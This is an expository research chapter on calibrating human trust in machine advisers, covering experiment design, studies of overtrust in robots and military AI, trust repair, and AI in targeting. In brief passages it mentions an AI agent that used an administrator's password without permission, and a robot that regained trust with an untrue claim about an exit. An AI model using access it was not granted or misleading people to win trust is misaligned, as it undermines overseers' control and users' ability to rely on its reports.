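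Participants first read the machine's accuracy and weights, and how their bonus works. They then train on 40 buildings with a base rate of 50%, and see what was inside after each one. The test has 20 buildings in each district. Participants know the district's base rate, but the outsides of the buildings give no clues. They don't see outcomes or their bonus until the end. They can go in or use the robot, but they can't check a building first, because that would reveal what was inside.

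At each building, the software records the participant's choice and how long it took. The mission clock then stops while the participant estimates the chance of a gunman and rates their trust in the machine on a slider. After each district, they rate the three components of trust separately. At the end, they answer a questionnaire and some factual questions, such as which readings lead the machine to recommend going in.

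Before collecting data, the experimenter should record what a well-calibrated participant would do in each cell. The table gives the chance, based on what the participant can see, that a gunman is in a building with a clear reading when the advice is to go in. "Robot" marks the cells where this chance is above 30%, so the participant should refuse the advice.

| Sensor accuracy | Program's weights | Reading displayed? | Base rate 35% | Base rate 50% | Base rate 65% |
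|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Same as participant's | No | 6% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | Same as participant's | Yes | 6% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | In a hurry | No | 14% | 23% | 36% (robot) |
| 90% | In a hurry | Yes | 6% | 10% | 17% |
| 75% | Same as participant's | No | 15% | 25% | 38% (robot) |
| 75% | Same as participant's | Yes | 15% | 25% | 38% (robot) |
| 75% | In a hurry | No | 21% | 33% (robot) | 48% (robot) |
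| 75% | In a hurry | Yes | 15% | 25% | 38% (robot) |

When the display hides the reading, a less accurate sensor and a hurried program raise the threat by almost the same amount, so the comparison between them is fair. Displaying the reading should restore trust in the hurried program's advice at these buildings, but it should not help when the problem is the less accurate sensor. It should also make no difference when the program shares the participant's weights, because that program recommends going in only after a clear reading. At buildings with an unclear reading, participants who can see it should refuse the hurried program's advice in every district.

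People will not switch from following to refusing at exactly 30%, so the experimenter should predict that refusals will rise with the figures in the table. The experimenter should also record how the component ratings should change and what would count as a leak. One possible rule is that a manipulation has leaked if it changes another component's rating by more than half as much as it changes the rating of the component it targets. The same record should include the analysis and the reasons for excluding participants.

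The sample size depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Participants' average trust in the Michigan experiments had a standard deviation of about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between the two levels of one component, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed is about

*N* = 4 × 0.20² × 7.84 / *d*².

Detecting a difference of 0.10 therefore requires about 126 people. Testing whether one component changes the effect of another takes four times as many, or about 502, for an effect of the same size. The simulation needs the larger number because telling whether people average or multiply their beliefs depends on detecting this kind of interaction. With eight machines and six orders of districts, 528 people would give 11 for each combination.

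Dropping one of the components would not reduce the number of participants needed, because every participant already contributes to each comparison. Adding more buildings would not help much either, since most of the variation is between people. If the budget allows only 240 people, the smallest interaction the study could reliably detect rises from about 0.10 to 0.14.

These figures apply to trust ratings, but choices need a separate calculation because they have only two outcomes. The experimenter can simulate many sets of participants' choices, analyse each set, and count how often the analysis finds the effect. The choice rule from Bhat and colleagues' simulation would be a starting point. Their simulated soldier follows the advice with a probability equal to his trust, and otherwise makes his own choice, usually the option with the better expected result.

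## Where trust breaks down and which component failed

The 24-cell design would record 31,680 choices from 528 people, and the analyst then has to find the trust breakdowns among them. Breakdowns take four forms:

- The soldier follows bad advice. He goes in without the armoured robot because the machine recommends it, although the chance of a gunman is above his cut-off.
- He rejects good advice. He waits for the robot although the chance of a gunman is below his cut-off, and loses 15 seconds.
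- His trust collapses after one failure. A single error lowers it so far that he refuses advice he should still follow.
- His trust stays high when the evidence should lower it. The errors mount up, but he keeps following the advice.

An analyst can detect the first two breakdowns from a single building, but needs a sequence of buildings to detect the others. The sign of a collapse is that the soldier rejects a run of good advice after an error, and the sign of unduly persistent trust is that he follows a run of bad advice. A fall in trust is not a breakdown if it changes no choice. For example, if the soldier's trust drops from 0.90 to 0.75 and his reliance threshold is 0.70, he still follows the advice, as he should.

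### Judging choices by what was knowable

Whether advice is good depends on the odds when it is given, not on the outcome. With a 90% accurate sensor and gunmen in half of the buildings, one in ten buildings that the drone reports as safe contains a gunman. A perfectly calibrated soldier whose cut-off is 30% follows all of those reports and sometimes gets shot. If the analyst scored his choices by their outcomes, each time he was shot would count as a breakdown in trust.

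Scoring decisions by outcome also hides breakdowns. In the district with a 65% base rate, when the hurried program advises going in and the display doesn't show the sensor reading, the chance of a gunman is 36%. The soldier should refuse, but if he goes in, he finds nobody 64% of the time, and in those cases the analyst would record a good decision.

In *The Development of Overtrust* (2021), participants imagined going on holiday and leaving a robot to feed their cat. They could call to check on the feeding, but only by missing something more enjoyable, such as a jungle trip. The robot failed after a set number of successful feedings, and the study counted participants who had decided not to call as cases of overtrust. But the experimenters scheduled the failure in advance, so it doesn't show that skipping the call was unreasonable. Whether it was unreasonable depends on how likely a failure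 seemed after so many successes, and on how much the participant cared about the cat and the trip.

Identifying the other two breakdowns requires a standard for how far an error should lower trust. If a soldier has seen the drone report correctly on 38 of 40 buildings, one more error lowers its record only from 95% to 93%. If he has seen it report on only one building and it was wrong, that error is nearly all the evidence he has, so his trust should fall steeply. A steep fall is also justified if the error reveals that the camera has come loose, because the old record no longer applies. But a drone that is right 90% of the time would make five or more errors in ten buildings only about once in 600 sets of ten. A soldier who still thinks it is 90% accurate after such a run is ignoring the evidence.

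Information was knowable if the person could see it, had heard it in the briefing, or could have worked it out in the time available, even if they did not notice or remember it.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, relied on advice. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they faced ten harder rounds, in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could not see all the aircraft's features clearly. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random.

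Participants were told either that the adviser had had "extensive testing and training" or that it was "still undergoing testing". They changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. In the statistical model, the description of thorough testing raised that rate by only about 1.7 percentage points for the AI and 1.6 for the analyst. The description had little effect except on people with above-average trust in AI.

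Skill at the task also affected how people responded to the AI's advice. People who got every practice round right changed their answers about 20% of the time after advice from a well-tested AI and 16% of the time after advice from one still in testing. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time. People with low practice scores generally paid little attention to whether the AI was well tested.

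The advice was equally poor under both descriptions, so nobody gained by preferring the well-tested adviser. But participants couldn't know that, and given what they knew, they should have relied on it more. The small difference in reliance suggests poor resolution, Lee and See's term for trust that barely responds to differences in capability.

Horowitz and Kahn also found that the chance of changing an answer after AI advice rose from 20% among people with the least background in AI to 25% among those in the middle, then fell to 16% among those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The pattern is suggestive, but changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, because half of the advice was right. Few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

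Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not. For the comparison group, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Elsewhere the paper gives overall rates about twice as high for both groups, so the ratios are more reliable than the levels.

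Kahn and colleagues counted mistakes only in the easier rounds with AI advice. This makes the scoring fair, because in those rounds people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

| Share of easier rounds with AI advice | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a right answer to follow wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not change their answer when the advice was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

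The first row is good evidence that the cadets were harder to mislead. When the AI was wrong, their estimated chance of following it was 8.3%, against 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, background in AI, attitudes to AI, age and sex. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may be the reason, but the groups differed in other ways. The cadets were much better at the task, with 77% of practice rounds right against 52%, and five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. They also took part in 2025, three years after the public did.

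Kahn and colleagues interpret the second row as rejection of good advice and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. The number of rounds casts doubt on this interpretation. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 702 people with five easier rounds each should have produced about 1,560 rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 1,592, about twice as many as it would if it covered only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. The 45% therefore seems to include people who rejected no advice, because their first answer was right, the AI agreed, and they kept it.

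Even when people keep their answer against good advice, they may be confident in themselves rather than distrustful of the machine, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. The mistake can still be deadly, and they cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

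### Changing a decision to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a robot could talk people out of their own judgement. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had shown. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

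| Result | In the laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, people followed a life-sized robot in the room no more than they followed a projection of it. People online changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanlike robot and 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that showed its verdict in a text box. People who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often, as did people who had been less sure of their first answer.

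Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and in one sense it was, because the robot's advice was worthless. It is less clear that participants could have known this. The frequent disagreement gave them little warning. If a person were right 72% of the time and the robot 90%, with independent errors, they would still disagree in six or more of 12 trials about 16% of the time.

Participants had no reason to think the robot was good at the task. It had no track record and had introduced itself as fallible. A person who is right 72% of the time should defer only to an adviser who is right more often. Yet in the online experiment, people rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Their mistake was therefore to start with too much trust in the robot's reliability, rather than to ignore evidence that it was failing. A short test with feedback before the mission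 might have corrected this.

### Abandoning a faulty robot, or following it

In two experiments from the Georgia Institute of Technology, people seem to have reacted in opposite ways to a robot's failure. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016), participants followed a robot through a simulated office on a computer screen. It led some straight to a meeting room and took others on a detour through another room. A fire alarm then sounded, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away. Of the participants who had been led straight to the meeting room, 71% followed the robot, compared with only 24% of those taken on the detour.

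That is a collapse in trust, but it did little harm. Of the 149 people across all versions of the experiment who did not follow the robot, 126 took the nearby marked exit and only five failed to get out in time. Ignoring the robot was a good choice when a marked exit was an equally short way out. The same drop in trust would have been a serious breakdown if following the robot had been the only safe way out.

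The other experiment, described in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), took place in a real building. A robot led volunteers to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read an article. For some of them, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The experimenters then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing towards a back exit, away from the marked door they had come in through.

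*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 participants in its main experiment followed a robot during an emergency, although half had seen it perform poorly minutes earlier. Because that half included only 13 people, the true share who would follow a robot after seeing it perform poorly could be as low as about 79%, which is still a large majority. The researchers then tested robots that performed worse, bringing the total to 42 volunteers. Some people followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it had broken down. Volunteers questioned it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

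The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. One of them, Alan Wagner, also thought that people believed such robots "know more about the world than they really do", which would be partly a failure of understanding. Volunteers would have had a clear reason to doubt the robot's directions if they knew that it used the same navigation system to find the conference room and the exit, but not if they thought it had a separate emergency system.

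Following a robot is also an imperfect sign of trust. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) uses the percentage of people who follow a robot as a measure of both its usefulness and their trust. In a smoky corridor, however, a person may follow a brightly lit robot simply because it is the easiest thing to see, so the robot can be useful without being trusted.

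The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers' conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. Indicating a malfunction may not be enough, given how the volunteers behaved after hearing that the robot had broken down. The robot was moving and pointing again by the time of the alarm, so they may have assumed someone had repaired it. A warning probably has to come when people are deciding whether to follow the robot.

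### Diagnosing the component

The same wrong choice can come from doubts about any of the three components or too much faith in them. To find the source, the analyst has to compare situations and test what makes the mistakes go away.

| Component that failed | Where mistakes should cluster | What should reduce them | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | After errors that the person has seen | A test record, or a run of correct reports | Showing the machine's weights |
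| Understanding | In unfamiliar cases | Reasons that reveal when the machine works and when it does not | An overall accuracy figure |
| Intent | Where the person's goals and the machine's seem to conflict | Showing the weights, or correcting them | An overall accuracy figure |

The table applies to both undertrust and overtrust. A soldier who does not understand the drone may reject its advice at a metal-walled building even though its radar works there, or follow its advice even though its heat sensor does not work there. Telling him whether the sensor works there should correct either mistake. A soldier who trusts the machine's intent too much follows a program that prioritizes speed at buildings where speed and safety conflict, and a better sensor would not help him.

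Comments in *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, fit the pattern for a failure of trust in intent. One participant granted that the adviser probably had "decent informational backing" but did not completely trust its moral reasoning. Another would use it for intelligence but not for advice. Evidence of its accuracy would presumably not have reassured them, since they already accepted its information as sound. But these are only comments, and the participants may have doubted that a machine can reason about morality at all, rather than that it shared their priorities.

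These invented results show how the diagnosis would work. Suppose 240 soldiers use a drone that is 90% accurate at every kind of building, and a program that has the same weights as they do. The briefing covers both facts. The program advises each soldier to enter four buildings, one in each situation, and the chance of a gunman is 10% every time. The advice is therefore always good, so every refusal is a mistake. Four groups of 60 see different displays, and the table gives the share of soldiers who refuse.

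| Situation (all figures invented) | Advice only | With the drone's overall record | With the reason for the advice | With the program's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary building | 12% | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| Straight after an error | 18% | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| Metal-walled building | 46% | 43% | 17% | 45% |
| Unit behind schedule | 41% | 39% | 22% | 20% |

Reliability is not the main problem. Refusals rise only slightly after an error, and with 60 soldiers in each group, the drop from 18% to 12% could easily be due to chance.

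Understanding seems to be the component that failed at the metal-walled buildings. Nearly half of the soldiers refuse there, and the drone's overall record does not help, because it came from ordinary buildings. Refusals fall to 17% when the display adds that the drone's radar can penetrate metal and detected nobody. Showing the weights makes no difference, so the soldiers do not seem to suspect the program's priorities at these buildings.

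The last row fits two components. Soldiers whose unit is running late may doubt the program's intent, suspecting that it is sending them in to save time. As expected from the table of patterns, refusals persist when soldiers see the accuracy record and fall when they see the weights. But refusals fall almost as much when soldiers see the reason for the advice, which suggests a lack of understanding. Soldiers who are told that the radar found nobody could be refusing less because they understand how the machine reached its advice, or because they see that the advice did not come from the timetable.

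Running late created a conflict between goals, but it might also have been new to these soldiers if their training missions always ran on time. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter could train new soldiers on late missions until lateness is routine, without telling them more about the weights. If the new soldiers stop refusing, the problem was mostly understanding, whereas if they keep refusing until they see the weights, it was mostly intent.

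Real data can be just as ambiguous. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, telling people with low trust in AI that the system had been thoroughly tested had little effect on them. They may have doubted the AI's intent, and 36% of all participants agreed that AI was sinister. But they may instead have disbelieved the description of the testing, which would be a doubt about reliability.

### Repairing trust

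Research on people suggests that the best way to repair trust depends on what went wrong. Robinette and colleagues describe a study by Schweitzer and others in which participants invested money with a partner who sometimes returned too little. Participants forgave an apparently honest mistake if the partner promised to do better, but an apology without a promise had no effect. They did not forgive deliberate deception.

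In another study they describe, participants judged a job applicant who had done something wrong in a previous job. After a failure of competence, the applicant benefited somewhat from taking the blame, for example by admitting to not knowing the law. After a breach of integrity, the applicant benefited from blaming outside pressure, such as orders from a boss. Admitting ignorance suggests a fault that the applicant can correct, but admitting dishonesty suggests that the applicant will be dishonest again.

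Robinette and colleagues tested trust repair in their simulated office. After the detour, the robot either apologised for taking so long or promised to guide better, on reaching the meeting room or later, during the emergency. Both messages significantly increased the share of people who followed the robot when given during the emergency, but neither did when given at the meeting room. The increase brought the share close to that for a robot that had made no detour. The message "This exit is closer" also worked during the emergency, but an empty speech bubble did not, so people were responding to more than a movement on the screen.

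The evidence that timing matters is stronger for promises than for apologies. When Robinette and colleagues compared early and late messages directly, the difference was significant only for the promise. Their comparison with the robot that said nothing is also uneven, because they excluded people who could not recall the robot's message. This removed 29% of participants, apparently none of them from the groups that had received no message. The remaining message groups had only 25 to 41 people each, who were probably more attentive than the people in the no-message groups.

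Other findings on timing disagree with theirs. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* cites a 2022 review by Esterwood and Robert, which found that apologies tend to work better soon after the failure. The review also found that explanations help less after a severe failure, that promises have inconsistent effects, and that no method is clearly best. A designer could reasonably have the machine acknowledge an error at once and mention it again at the next decision, but nobody has shown that this combination works best.

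None of the messages made the robot a better guide. "This exit is closer" was untrue, since the two exits were about equally far away, and participants did not try to check it. A robot that regains people's trust this way may only move them from rejecting good advice to following bad advice. A repair should be judged by whether people afterwards follow the machine when it is right and refuse it when it is wrong.

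After an error of competence, the drone could report what caused the error and what has changed, such as a cleaned camera lens, and then perform well. After a failure of understanding, it could explain which cases are affected so that the soldier does not start to doubt it in all the others.

Breaches of intent are harder to repair, and there is much less evidence about them for machines. The planned games in which a robot takes points for itself could provide some. If the findings about people carry over, an apology from a machine that put its timetable first would do little to restore trust. Tracing the breach to something outside the machine's control, such as a wrong setting, might help, provided that explanation is true and the soldier can see that someone has corrected the problem. For the developer whose agent used an administrator's password without permission, changing the password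 is more useful than a promise from the agent to stop.

### Sufficient trust

*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* argues that teams should aim for enough trust to do the task at hand, which it calls "satisficing", rather than try to restore the trust they had before. If trust is too low, the team can raise it or give people more control so that the task requires less trust. If the machine's abilities no longer suit the task, the team should lower its trust.

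In the building search, trust is "enough" when it is above the reliance threshold. The soldier in the earlier example needed twelve successes to regain all his lost trust, but the last eight would not have changed his decision because he was already above the threshold after the first four.

The machine's trustworthiness should set an upper limit on how much the soldier trusts it. For example, a drone that is right 80% of the time is not accurate enough to follow if a gunman would do three times as much harm. Messages that raised the soldier's trust above the threshold would lead him to follow advice he should refuse. He should call up the armoured robot instead, so that his safety does not depend on the drone being right.

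The proposal applies the same idea to a machine's autonomy. An unreliable drone flying near civilians would hand control back to a person, while a slow rover mapping an empty building could work alone. The team would agree on these rules before the mission. Such rules address doubts about intent better than an apology does, because people make the choices in which values conflict. They work only if someone has the time and skill to take over, and an air-defence operator with seconds to respond may have neither.

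To detect low trust, the machine would have to estimate trust during the mission. The proposal suggests using signs such as how often people override the machine, how closely they watch it and how far they stand from it. In a study with 22 participants, each working with two robots, the experimenters deliberately interrupted communication with the robots. One participant said afterwards, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." Changes in trust correlated with how closely the person's movements matched those of the robot they used most.

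These signs measure how much people trust the machine, but not whether that trust is justified. A soldier who overrides a speed-focused program at dangerous buildings is behaving sensibly, but the program could classify his overrides as a loss of trust and try to restore it. Someone needs to check first whether the advice he refused was good.

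## How far simulated decisions predict real ones

Suppose participants in a simulation reject a drone's good advice at metal-walled buildings, and an army wants to know whether its soldiers will do the same in a real town. The inference rests on four premises:

1. The simulated choice resembles the real one in its costs and dangers.
2. The participants resemble the people who will do the job.
3. What people say about their trust tracks what they do.
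4. The threats in the experiment cover those that will occur.

How well the premises need to hold depends on what is being predicted. In the invented results for metal-walled buildings, 46% of soldiers refused the advice when it came alone and 17% when the display gave a reason. If real danger doubled everyone's odds of refusing, those shares would become 63% and 29%. The simulation would have badly underestimated refusals but correctly shown that giving a reason reduces them. A comparison between two displays still holds if a distortion affects both in much the same way, but it fails if soldiers under fire don't read the display.

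### Real stakes

A participant who meets a simulated gunman risks only a few points and perhaps some money. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, compared real and imaginary stakes by asking people to choose between safer and riskier lotteries. When real prizes were 20 times larger, people chose more cautiously, but making imaginary prizes 20 times larger had little effect. The experiment didn't involve advice from a machine, but it suggests that people who only imagine a large loss will take risks that they would avoid if the loss were real.

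This could drastically change the soldier's decision. If he would wait 5,000 seconds to avoid a wound, instead of 50, his cut-off for using the armoured robot falls from 0.30 to 0.003. With gunmen in half of the buildings, he should then follow a "safe" report only from a drone that is at least 99.7% accurate. With a less accurate drone, he would send in the robot every time, whatever the drone reported.

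But waiting in a real street is dangerous too. If 15 seconds in the open is as bad for him as 1,500 seconds of harmless delay, his cut-off returns to 0.30. An experimenter therefore needs to reproduce the ratio between the two dangers, which is possible with small stakes, but in most laboratory versions waiting is slow without being dangerous.

Physical surroundings may also change behaviour. In the Georgia Tech evacuation experiments, most people who did the task on a computer screen abandoned a robot that had taken them on a detour, while everyone in the main experiment, held in a smoky building, followed the robot. The two tasks differed in other ways, so the smoke may not explain the contrast. Still, a designer who had run only the screen version would have expected undertrust, when the problem in the building was overtrust.

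### Students, cadets and pilots

Wrong advice misled West Point cadets about half as often as it misled the public, and language models used in place of participants are even less like trained operators. General attitude surveys are a poor way to correct for these differences. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) cites a survey in which 70% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, against 25% in the United States. It also cites earlier research on negative attitudes to robots, in which Americans had the most positive views of any group. A simulation of American soldiers would be very different depending on which of these findings was used to set their starting trust.

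Data on the operators themselves are scarce. Konaev and colleagues found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI studied trust directly. Most tried to build trust into the machine through features such as transparency and robustness.

Operators are also hard to recruit in large numbers. With 40 pilots, the building-search design could reliably detect only differences in trust of about 0.18 or more between two levels of a component, and it would almost certainly miss interactions. Researchers can run the full design on the public and then repeat its one or two most important comparisons with operators. If reasons help both groups at metal-walled buildings, that would support the second premise, even if pilots refuse less often overall.

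### Ratings and actions

Many experiments record what people say about a machine and assume they would act accordingly. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence. The average correlation between the two across people was quite low, so those who trusted a machine more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied the machine's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as dependence.

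If measures of trust and reliance both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.30 between them, for example, would mean that the more trusting of two randomly chosen people relies more on the machine about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation that weak would be little help in predicting what one soldier will do.

The reliance threshold partly explains the low correlation between trust ratings and reliance. Soldiers who put the drone's accuracy at 0.75 and 0.95 give different ratings, but both follow its "safe" reports if the threshold is 0.70. If everyone's estimate is above the threshold, everyone follows the reports, and ratings cannot predict differences in behavior. Trust can still have a strong effect near the threshold. To detect that effect, an experimenter has to choose threats that put the threshold in the middle of people's accuracy estimates.

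Asking people what they would do does not solve the problem. In Lin and colleagues' urban scenes, people's answers closely matched their confidence in the robot's verdict, but nobody had to act on those answers. Ratings remain useful for comparing groups and diagnosing why people refuse, but predictions of behaviour should be based on the choices people make.

### Records of how people use software agents

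Companies that run software agents, by contrast, have data on many choices but almost no ratings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. But they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

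Those two figures rose together, so approval and interruption cannot be opposite ends of one scale of trust. A more likely explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when it goes wrong. Anyone who measured trust by approvals alone would have concluded that these users had become less watchful.

The records cover real work with consequences, which is their advantage over any laboratory task, but they don't show why people behave as they do. Users who came to distrust the agent may have left, so the experienced group may consist of people who were satisfied from the start. Experienced users may also give the agent different tasks. A developer who approves a fortieth request in one afternoon may trust the agent or may just be tired.

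An approval rate alone also doesn't measure calibration. Suppose 95 of every 100 requests are harmless and 5 would do damage. A developer who approves only the harmless requests has an approval rate of 95%. So does one who approves 95% of requests without reading them, but that developer approves nearly all the damaging ones. To tell the two apart, a company would have to record which approved actions someone later reversed. It could also plant a few bad requests, with a safeguard that stops them from running, and count how many each user approves.

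### The Air Force's decision sprints

Military exercises use real operators, so they might seem to settle the second premise and much of the first. Since 2025, the US Air Force has run a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the third, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators worked with seven teams of software developers. The developers' tools generated courses of action, which are plans for a sequence of military moves. A plan for a bomber attack, for example, has to cover the aircraft's route, refuelling and protection from air defences.

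The results come from a release on DVIDS, the US military's media service.

| | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate plans | About 19 minutes | Under one minute, and "up to 90% faster" than traditional methods |
| Plans that were viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97%, for the best machine |

The machine figures are initial results from Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team that runs the programme. The release gives percentages without the number of plans behind them. The comparison is uneven because it sets the best machine against typical human performance. Some of the best machine's lead over the others could also be luck. If seven equally good machines differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the top one would score about 7 points above their average.

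Even if the figures are exactly right, they describe the tools' performance, which concerns their trustworthiness. Calibrated trust would show in whether the operators accepted good plans and rejected bad ones. When 97% of plans are valid, a crew that accepts everything is right 97% of the time, and a crew that spots every flaw does only 3 percentage points better. At that rate, collecting 60 invalid plans to test the operators' judgement would require about 2,000 plans. As machines improve, blind acceptance becomes less harmful on average and also harder to detect.

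The release says trust "steadily increased", but bases this on participants' remarks. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point. Her trust may have been well calibrated, because she noticed the plans were incomplete and used them accordingly, but her account doesn't show whether the other operators did the same.

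In May 2026, the Air Force held a larger experiment, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley) presents it as a test of whether different AI tools could work together. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports that the tools identified possible targets and other entities, matched them with available forces, and generated courses of action. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way but that initial trends showed "a significant acceleration in decision-making speed". He gave no validity figure with that remark. Another sprint, described in ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, collected data on operators' workload, which affects whether people have time to check a machine but does not measure trust.

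### Pilots and the ground-collision system

Research on the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) examined trust directly, among pilots whose lives were at stake. The system compares a fighter's path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The US Air Force began fitting it to operational F-16s in 2014.

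For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots about how their opinions of Auto-GCAS had formed and changed. The pilots generally trusted the system but kept what the researchers called a healthy scepticism. They tended to attribute its faults to hardware problems, and they based their trust partly on its performance, including the lives it had saved. A display cue that anticipated the system's intervention could change how they flew.

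That last finding is hard to get from a short experiment, because people need time to adapt their habits to a machine. The pilots' trust also came partly from events that had happened to other people, which most laboratory tasks exclude. A participant alone at a screen learns only from the briefing and their own 40 buildings.

Unlike the sprints, the interviews cover trust under real danger, but they cannot establish how often pilots trusted the system when they should not have, or what would have changed their minds. Auto-GCAS is also an unusual case. It acts only when the pilot has not, so the pilot has no advice to accept or reject in the final seconds. The pilot's main decision is whether to leave it switched on. Every pilot also shares the system's purpose of keeping the aircraft from hitting the ground, so the study provides little evidence about trust when the machine's priorities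 are in doubt.

### Threats that nobody tested

A self-driving car crash shows how the fourth premise can fail. According to Konaev and colleagues, the Uber car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 used a system that had recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulations. Investigators found that it was much worse at recognising people who behaved unexpectedly, such as by crossing away from a crosswalk or walking beside a bicycle.

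The same gap can affect tests of trust. In the third DASH experiment, the simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. This was a sensible workaround, but it meant the operators' trust developed with tools that did not have to process full weather data.

An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing the threats. Suppose the drone is right 90% of the time at ordinary buildings and 50% of the time at metal-walled ones, which made up 5% of the buildings in testing, so its average accuracy was 88%. If gunmen learn about the weakness and fight in a district where 60% of the buildings have metal walls, its average there falls to 66%, below the soldier's reliance threshold of 70%, even though neither the drone nor the soldier has changed. Soldiers who had learned only the average would keep following the drone's advice, while those who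 knew how the sensor worked could adjust at once.

An experimenter cannot test every threat, but can test the machine's known weaknesses more often than they would occur by chance and report the results for each weakness separately. The army can then recalculate the average result when the mix of buildings changes.

### Tempo, command and responsibility

A building search on a screen leaves out most of the pressures of targeting in war. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, sifted data and flagged potential targets for US commanders in the 2026 war with Iran. The Pentagon says that people make every lethal decision. The law holds commanders responsible for those decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI.

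A US strike in February hit an Iranian elementary school. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children died. Some Democrats in Congress asked whether AI had been partly at fault.

At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses argued that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, and critics warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, a commentary in War on the Rocks, goes further and argues that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed. Records of how long reviewers spent on each target and how many bad targets they rejected could test these claims.

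The warning deserves a test because reviewers may not have time to check every proposal. If a machine proposes 60 targets an hour and a proper check takes five minutes, one reviewer can check only 12 of them in that hour. The other 48 have to wait, or someone has to decide on them by trust alone. In the Michigan task, by contrast, the next building appeared only when the participant was ready, and the clock stopped during the trust rating.

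Decisions made in quick succession also affect one another. At a September conference, Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which makes weapons against drones, said that an officer under drone attack worries about running out of interceptors. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports his view that trust in a system is crucial when there are only seconds to respond. Hiatt has products to sell, but his point about interceptors doesn't depend on them. An interceptor fired at a false target is unavailable later, so as the stock shrinks, each remaining one becomes more valuable and the cut-off for firing rises. The building search would capture this effect if the armoured robot's battery allowed only 15 uses.

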